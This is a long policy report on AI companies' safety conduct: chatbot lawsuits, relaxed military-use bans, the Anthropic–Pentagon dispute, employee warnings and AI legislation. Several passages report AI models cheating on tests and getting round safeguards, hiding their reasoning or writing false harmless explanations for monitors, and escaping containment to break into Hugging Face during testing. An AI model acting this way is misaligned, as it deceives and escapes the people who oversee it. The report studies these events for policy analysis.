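Evidence that a court has tested is more useful. In May 2026, during Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to read from his own diary. Florida's complaint quotes a passage about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company: "Making the money for us sounds great and all." OpenAI would not publish that in a statement of principles. But the passage is weak evidence about safety, because a company can want money and still test carefully.

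Defendants present evidence selectively too. OpenAI told the court in the California family's case that ChatGPT had directed the boy more than 100 times to seek help. The family's allegations could also be true, since a chatbot can give both good and terrible advice to the same person at different times. A reader would need the full conversations to judge which was typical.

In a Florida inquiry into an April 2025 shooting, OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had given only factual answers available from public sources, according to Faegre Drinker (2026). This legal defence uses the marginal-risk argument from the safety frameworks. The argument is stronger when a chatbot gives facts that anyone can look up than when it has months of sympathetic conversation with a user.

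### Character.AI settles and xAI restricts Grok

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. Families began suing the company in 2024 over harm to children. In November 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, giving up part of its audience. Kentucky then sued the company in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the first state action against an AI chatbot.

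The ban came after the families' suits but before the first state suit. A company that relies on young users is unlikely to give them up without outside pressure, so the lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, along with bad publicity and the threat of new laws. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle several of the families' cases without disclosing the terms. The settlements spared those families a long trial, but they also meant that the companies' internal records were not tested in open court and that no judge or jury decided whether the chatbot had caused a death.

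The timing is more informative in xAI's case. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often did so and posted the results publicly. On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool on the network to paying subscribers, which did little for the victims because paying users could continue. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. On 14 January, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. California's attorney general opened an investigation the same day, and a group of 35 attorneys general later wrote to the company.

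Governments acted between the first restriction and the second, which went much further. Government pressure is the most likely reason for the change, although X may also have worried about advertisers and app stores. xAI's framework did not cover this kind of abuse, so it gave nobody a reason to test for it before release. Yet the harm was easy to foresee, because people had used other image generators this way for years.

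### How four companies relaxed their military bans

In January 2024, OpenAI removed the ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons. In November 2024, Meta made an exception to its ban on military uses so that US national security agencies and their contractors could use Llama. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

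Anthropic relaxed its rules for particular customers. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

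In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The companies had reasons besides money to relax their rules, including a sincere belief that democratic governments should have the best technology. But if a company drops a ban as a large market opens, the ban is poor evidence that the company ever considered the use unacceptable.

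### Anthropic refuses the Pentagon two uses

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but refused to lift its bans on autonomous killing and mass domestic surveillance.

Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that mistakes could have grave consequences, which is a safety concern in the engineering sense. On surveillance, he argued mainly that AI makes things possible that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law. That objection would still apply to a perfectly reliable model, and might be stronger.

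On 24 February 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that his concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

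Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, so the timing alone does not show that OpenAI accepted everything Anthropic had refused.

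Anthropic's refusal is some of the best available evidence of what a company will give up for its principles. The company presented evidence in court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The dispute also brought Anthropic admiring publicity, but starting a fight with the President would be an unreasonable risk to take for publicity.

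Critics see the refusal as overreach. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), the America First Policy Institute objects to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". This is a serious concern if a supplier can switch off a model in the middle of an operation. But the district court found that Anthropic could not do this once the Pentagon had deployed Claude. Anthropic also could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Its two bans were "a purely contractual limit", so if the Pentagon had agreed to them, Anthropic would have had to trust it to comply.

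### Two courts reach opposite results

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and had no good reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

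On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on supply chain security. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had acted over an essential contract term and had not punished Anthropic for its views on regulation. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had dealt with one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and regarded it as an ordinary problem because the agency had been using the commercial version and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

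In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's order prevents it from banning contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

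The two courts ruled on the government's powers and did not have to decide whether Claude was reliable enough to select human targets. A final victory for either side would therefore not show whether Anthropic's safety argument was right. The case is far more useful for the emails and contract terms it made public.

### Why these limits sit outside safety frameworks

Companies keep military use out of their frameworks largely because frameworks cover what a model can do, while usage policies cover what a customer may do with it. The same model can recognise a tank in a satellite picture for a human analyst or for an autonomous weapon, so a capability threshold can't separate the two uses. A contract can allow one and forbid the other, and it can give different customers different permissions. Anthropic, for example, lets the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations that it would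 forbid a criminal to carry out.

On this view, the arrangement is a sensible division of labour. Frameworks cover a few disasters that a company must prevent before release, product teams correct faults as they appear, and contracts deal with particular customers. OpenAI replaced its flattering model within days, though no framework required it to. If frameworks covered every harm, the people assessing biological weapons might spend much of their time on lesser problems such as flattery.

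The less charitable reading is that companies define safety narrowly and leave everything else to rules that are easy to change. Four developers relaxed their military policies in about two years. Companies also change their safety frameworks, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, but they have to publish the new version, whereas they can rewrite a customer's contract in private.

Usage policies also protect the company from its users more than they protect the users. In the California case, OpenAI argued that the boy had broken its terms of use, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. A suicidal teenager can break the self-harm rule just by talking about his plans, so the rule does little to protect him.

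The division of labour makes sense for military use, where the danger depends heavily on the customer and where Anthropic showed that a company can take a contractual limit very seriously. It makes much less sense for chatbots that harm their users, because the danger comes from the product and exists from the day of release. OpenAI more or less conceded this when it said that problems with a model's personality should be able to block a launch.

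Evidence is also growing that companies can test for such harms in advance. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. In later work on risks that become clear only over time, OpenAI gave its model short safety summaries of earlier exchanges. Safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. A company that can measure how safely its model responds could also set a minimum score and refuse to release any model that falls below it.

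## What employees say

Employees see unreleased models and overruled objections, and they can describe both without a court order. For example, some of OpenAI's testers thought the flattering version of GPT-4o felt slightly off, which outsiders know only because the company later wrote about it. But contented employees rarely say so publicly, many employees own shares, and some have signed agreements that limit what they can say.

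### Two warnings in 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough compute. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of its compute. Leike worried most about machines smarter than people, and he wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for its next models, including work on alignment, security, monitoring and effects on society. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but Kahn's sources supported his complaint about compute.

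That same month, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. These terms explained why few former employees had spoken so bluntly. OpenAI dropped them after the report and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The risks they listed ran from inequality and misinformation to loss of control and human extinction, and they did not rank them. They asked AI companies for four promises, which the website AI for Less Suffering summarises:

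- The company will not use agreements that stop people criticising it over risks.
- Employees can report concerns internally, with anonymity they can verify.
- Employees may raise concerns about risks with regulators and the public.
- The company will not retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last promise is the hardest for a company to accept because it gives employees wide discretion to decide when the other routes have failed.

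### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon spent three years researching how to train new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. He was worried that AI could improve itself until people could no longer control it.

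Coxon thought OpenAI's staff did not understand how much was at stake. Anthropic's staff did, he wrote, but they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions and, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, wanted a pause in development.

Coxon, who had worked at Anthropic for only four months, said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because he thought a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its rules, and his forecast about its incentives is not evidence of misconduct.

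Coxon's departure cost him money, which makes his sincerity easier to believe. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, while the company was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) mentions critics who think such warnings are hype meant to raise valuations. That may be true of some executives, but it is a poor explanation for Coxon's warnings. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as Anthropic.

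Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team working on oversight, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

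Hubinger's number is a personal judgement with no past cases to check it against, but it isn't eccentric. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of advanced AI.

### More than a thousand employees sign a statement

Coxon had already signed a milder statement, "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of frontier companies published on 28 July 2026. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces the full text. The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow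 down yet.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list that day, when it had 1,134 signers. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. The table shows Andrew Trask's count of signers by the evening of 28 July, as quoted by Mowshowitz. Trask took the staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Signers | Staff | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
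| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The 1.9% given for the share of Google staff who signed is probably too high, because the staff figure appears to cover only Google DeepMind, while the signers included people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business. The saved list also has 62 signers from Meta. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

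Anthropic's share may be higher only because people who worry about loss of control prefer to work there. Leike, for example, signed as an Anthropic employee. It is also unclear what the other 90% of Anthropic's staff thought. Some surely disagreed, and others may never have seen the statement or may dislike signing things.

Signing also put few employees at odds with their managers, because Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. The request was mild enough to attract people who disagreed about most other things. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that a phrase like "emerging risks" could mean anything from hacking incidents to the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice because it let more people sign.

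The comments that 70 signers had left by then are more informative. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, but said it pressured companies to cut corners on safety. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. These three seem fairly comfortable with the present pace and want to be able to slow down later if necessary.

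Other signers wanted change sooner. David Clyde, who works on training OpenAI's models, feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams "have to sprint to prevent new risks to society every few months" and would eventually hit problems that need more time. His comment is useful evidence about deadlines because it describes the work as well as a fear about the future.

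### Doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies about whether to release their best models. They said that by November many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that these models had been difficult or impossible to contain in some internal tests.

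The risk is again loss of control. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests they are rewarded for passing, which can include getting round their safeguards. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false, harmless explanation for the people monitoring them.

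The sources disagreed on a remedy. Some thought the problem was fixable, others wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and a third group wanted to stop training new ones.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from customers who would misuse it, but gives much less protection against a model that escapes. The model that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

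Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep models internal. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason given for keeping them internal was to avoid helping competitors, followed by the limited supply of compute. A company that says it is withholding its best model for safety might therefore have withheld it for profit anyway, and outsiders would know less about the model.

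Mills's sources are anonymous, and "many employees" can't be turned into a number. Even if all the sources worked at the two companies, they would be only about 0.2% of the staff, based on Trask's figures. But their account fits what the companies have disclosed, such as the escape that led OpenAI to pause training in September.

### Employees who worry about other harms

Some employees have left over harms that safety frameworks mostly ignore, although those who attract the most attention talk about extinction. In February 2026, the OpenAI researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised that adverts would not influence answers, but Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026) reports that Hitzig feared the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules". Advertisers could then exploit the trust of people who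 had confided in the chatbot.

Mrinank Sharma, the Anthropic researcher who had studied flattery, left the same week. In his letter, he described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most" and several connected crises, including AI. He did not ask Anthropic for specific changes, such as a new rule, so his letter is hard to use as evidence about the company's priorities.

In a third case, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January for alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. The dismissal came soon after her objections, but the timing alone cannot show why OpenAI dismissed her.

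Interview studies reach employees who would not announce a resignation on social media. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. Most were interview studies, with an average of 27 participants. More than 120 of the 161 mentioned that companies often give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Five of the nine reviewers worked at Microsoft, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate this problem.

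The figure counts studies, not employees, and a study may include a complaint that only one participant made. Deng and colleagues also found progress. In earlier studies, tests for discrimination usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a scandal, and one company had told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities". Since 2023, more participants have described specialist jobs and routine tests, though many still lacked the training or organisational support to do the work well.

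In 2023, Sanna Ali and colleagues published interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics when their colleagues were working towards product launches, and they found it hard to measure their work in companies that reward measurable results. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. Staff who cannot block a launch have to persuade the product team to fix a fault, so their influence depends heavily on these relationships.

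### What staff mean by safety

Employees' definitions of safety vary with their jobs. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports interviews with developers who build products on top of AI models. When asked an open question about "AI safety", they talked about invented facts, privacy leaks, bias and unreliable software. A chatbot that gives a toddler's parent the adult dose of a medicine would be a typical safety problem for them. Four studies in Deng and colleagues' review compared priorities within responsible AI, and their participants consistently put privacy first.

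Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and got a very different answer. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But only seven of the 25 worked at frontier companies at the time, and four others had done so before. The interviewers invited 182 people, some of whom they found by searching for papers on subjects such as an "intelligence explosion". People who write about a risk, or agree to spend an hour discussing it, are more likely to think it matters.

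Studies of responsible AI are similarly biased because they mostly recruit people who work on fairness or privacy. The gap between the two sets of answers therefore does not show that either group is wrong. A company that asked only its alignment researchers, or only its privacy engineers, would get a misleading picture of what worries its staff.

### What keeps employees quiet

OpenAI's old exit terms were an unusually crude way to silence people, and ordinary confidentiality agreements still restrict what employees can disclose. Nearly a quarter of the signers on the list that akrolsmir saved were anonymous, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported the statement. The anonymous signers may have feared how their managers, or strangers on the internet, would react.

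Owning shares in the company also discourages employees from voicing concerns, though less openly. An employee who thinks a model is too dangerous to sell may lose a great deal of money if the company agrees. This should make staff understate their worries, at least when they are asking for a halt. They have less reason to understate how powerful a model is, because claims of extraordinary power can raise the share price even when they are made as warnings.

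Legal protection for whistleblowers helps mainly when someone has broken a rule. Coxon disclosed no violation, so a reporting office would have had little to investigate. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) says that breaches of AI rules may not be clear-cut, and recommends that such an office advise people before they report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) raises the question of whether to protect contractors too. Covering them would cost more, but it would matter if a company hired outsiders to test its models.

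Hubinger and Marks criticised the whole industry under their own names, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of dissent. But their criticism was close to what their chief executive believes, which makes it easier to tolerate. Anthropic may be less tolerant of staff who raise less popular complaints, such as a fault in a product that sells well.

### Which risks matter, and how much to give up for them

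Employees who speak publicly and their managers mostly agree about the risk of loss of control, but they disagree about how much a company should sacrifice while its rivals carry on. Amodei, who has himself called for slower development, replied to Coxon's resignation by saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Amodei's October reply to a critic. In it, he repeated his argument that rivals copy a careful company, and added that the company's example is far more effective if it is at the frontier. He also listed choices that had cost Anthropic money, including its strict filters against biological weapons. On this view, Anthropic can give up a lot for safety as long as it stays near the frontier.

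Coxon objected to that condition. He thought his colleagues sometimes showed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped them justify pressing ahead. If a company must stay at the frontier to do any good, almost any risk can seem worth taking to stay there. Amodei's argument is weaker if rivals mainly copy Anthropic's speed rather than its safeguards.

Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become. This is hard to reconcile with Marks's impression that senior people worry most. They could both be right if executives fear superintelligence in general but hear too little about particular test results. Mills's sources also worked at more than one company.

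Hitzig's complaint, by contrast, concerns a harm that no frontier framework treats as a reason to stop. Sarah Shoker, a former OpenAI team leader, thinks talk of extinction distracts from present harms. She gave the Associated Press the example of military AI systems that "are already used to kill people". A longer pause before the next model would not resolve these critics' objections, because they think the company would still be working on the wrong risks.

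Open letters are a poor way to find out how common either complaint is. Outsiders could survey all staff anonymously, asking how long a delay each person would accept and which harms would justify it. The survey would also reach employees who think the company's priorities are about right and currently have little reason to speak up.

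## Which laws companies support and oppose

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" addressed their request to the US government. Their employers also lobby governments, through letters, testimony and draft bills, and some executives spend money on elections. A company that helps pass a strict law gives up more than one that writes its own strict framework, because it cannot rewrite the law when its plans change. But supporting a bill that has no chance of passing commits a company to very little, so a company's position is most informative when the bill might pass.

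### From SB 1047 to SB 315

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an auditor every year, report incidents within 72 hours and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care to prevent a disaster.

OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that such rules were a matter for the federal government and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Google and Meta opposed it too, and Meta was particularly worried about the bill's effect on models it released for anyone to download and modify. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported it.

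In July 2024, Anthropic asked legislators to remove a planned new agency from the bill and to stop the state from enforcing safety standards before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted much of this, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", without endorsing it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires much less. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but the law does not require outside audits or make developers liable for disasters. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before Newsom signed it. In a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Dario Amodei says the company had argued for a stronger version when supporting AI regulation was politically dangerous.

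In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, counts SB 53 among the laws the company "has supported". That description is generous, because in August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking California to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency.

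New York weakened its RAISE Act before the governor signed it in December 2025. The version the legislature passed would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the final version, which was much closer to California's SB 53. They also both supported Illinois's SB 315 in 2026.

By 2026, the two companies agreed on laws that made developers publish their plans and report what went wrong. Most frontier developers had already voluntarily promised to do much of this, so the laws required little change from them. Such laws can still be useful because they also apply to careless companies and make it harder for careful ones to abandon these practices.

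### Two proposals in June 2026

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for a federal law. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts rules that states have already tried and then overrides, or preempts, state laws on the same risks.

Anthropic previously campaigned mainly for transparency, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments should be able to block dangerous models. The proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

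Amodei explained the change in an essay with the same title. In 2023 and 2024, he wrote, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He argued that detailed rules would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks, while transparency would produce evidence for better rules later. After Claude Mythos Preview showed how well a model could hack, Amodei concluded that it was time for binding rules. He compared them to the rules that require aircraft to pass technical tests before carrying passengers.

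The table compares the two companies' positions on legislators' main demands. It draws mostly on the June proposals and includes later changes where they matter.

| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a self-written safety framework | Yes, with regular risk reports | Yes, with reports on each model |
| Report serious incidents | Yes, promptly | Yes for released models; since September, also some incidents in testing |
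| Outside audits | Yes, with a published review | Yes, every year, plus technical assessments |
| Government power to block a release | Yes, with safeguards against misuse | No in June; shared rules on when to stop in September |
| Liability and penalties | Fines tied to global revenue | Enforceable penalties and no "blanket safe harbors" |
| Rules to protect children | Leave to the states | Leave to the states; supports a California bill on companion chatbots |
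| Rules against discrimination | Leave to the states | Not on its list of subjects for the states |

AI companies disagree most clearly over who decides whether a dangerous model can be released. OpenAI proposes eventually requiring the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal agency. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could go ahead without penalty. If CAISI found a model dangerous, the developer could publish the finding with a reply and still release the model.

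OpenAI's reason is partly that CAISI would need more staff, money and access to secure computers before it could do the job well, and that a slow agency could delay harmless models. Anthropic also worries that the power could be misused, but wants to limit it to four risks and protect companies from political favouritism.

OpenAI's position on reporting incidents changed after its own models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test in July. Its June plan would have required reports about "deployed models", so it would not have covered the attack. By September, OpenAI wanted companies to notify an organisation promptly if a model under test broke into that organisation's protected systems and read, changed or destroyed confidential information.

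OpenAI's record on liability is less consistent than the table suggests. Wired reported in April 2026 that the company had backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI could argue that these conditions limit the shield, but a developer that met them would still not be liable to victims' families.

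### The draft that Anthropic did not publish

The main federal bill on frontier AI is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It grew out of a June draft, which Roll Call covered in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft "represents the proposals" in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft departs from the framework on several important points. The table compares both documents with the FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes it in its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

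| Question | Anthropic's framework, June | Anthropic's leaked draft, October | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a model? | Qualified evaluators, under standards from government and industry | Evaluators who register and certify themselves | Evaluators with a licence from the Commerce Department |
| When can the government block a model? | When it poses a significant risk of catastrophe | When a foreseeable risk of catastrophe is imminent | When a catastrophic risk is present or impending |
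| Who decides? | The government, with limits on its power | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it | The Secretary of Commerce, subject to a hearing and court review |
| What happens to state laws? | Congress overrides them only if the federal law is at least as strong as the framework | Congress overrides laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting | Congress overrides laws on the same subjects |

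Under the leaked draft, an evaluator who finds that a model already on sale can guide an amateur through making a pathogen has 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which must then build its own case and take it to court. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the judge would not have to defer to the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. The draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale.

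Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend the model before arguing the case. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The main difference from Anthropic's draft is that the company would bear the losses from a suspension during the dispute, rather than the public bearing the risk of delay.

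Anthropic has reasons to want a judge involved. The Commerce Department suspended its Fable 5 model within days of release, and the Pentagon tried to cut the company off from defence contractors after it refused two uses of Claude. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thinks Anthropic is "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. Given this history, Anthropic could sincerely want strong safety rules and still distrust the officials who would apply them.

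But that doesn't explain why the draft would let evaluators certify themselves. It lets developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If evaluators don't need licences, a developer could still choose the one that asked the fewest questions. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In his June essay, Amodei had called for private evaluators authorised and inspected by the government, which would have limited this problem.

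The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, argues that this might make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law. His concern seems justified, since the draft would replace several ways to get a model blocked with one that is difficult to use.

Hashim criticises the draft in an opinion piece but still considers it better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, on models that escape containment and on the risks of automated AI research. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, after the criticism, Anthropic told legislators that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Amodei later accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

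The FRONTIER Act is not especially strict either. A developer's safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and the developer could estimate those benefits generously. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would need continuous assessment by a licensed evaluator. A company that earned $2 billion and spent $3 billion in that time would need only an annual audit of whether it followed the rules. Anthropic's June framework would require an independent evaluator for such a company too.

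Bullock still called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". His comment appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise for the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that quotes think tanks and advocacy groups but no AI developer. TechNet, a trade association of technology executives, welcomed "the continued evolution of the conversation" but did not endorse the bill. Trade associations make it harder to work out what individual companies want, because a statement that all members can accept tends to have little substance.

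### Calls to slow down

In the summer of 2026, company leaders also began to say that AI development might have to slow down. In June, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's research institute, called for a way for leading developers and governments to slow or pause development together, Quartz (2026) reported. After the Hugging Face attack, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare for more capable models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

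*Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for companies around the world to slow the rate at which they make their models more capable, according to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026). He had come to believe that investing in safety research was not enough, because the research could not keep up. He wanted independent auditors to check companies, and he wanted governments to cooperate on rules. He did not want development to stop, and expected progress to feel fast even after a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon publicly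 agreed that the pace should be slower.

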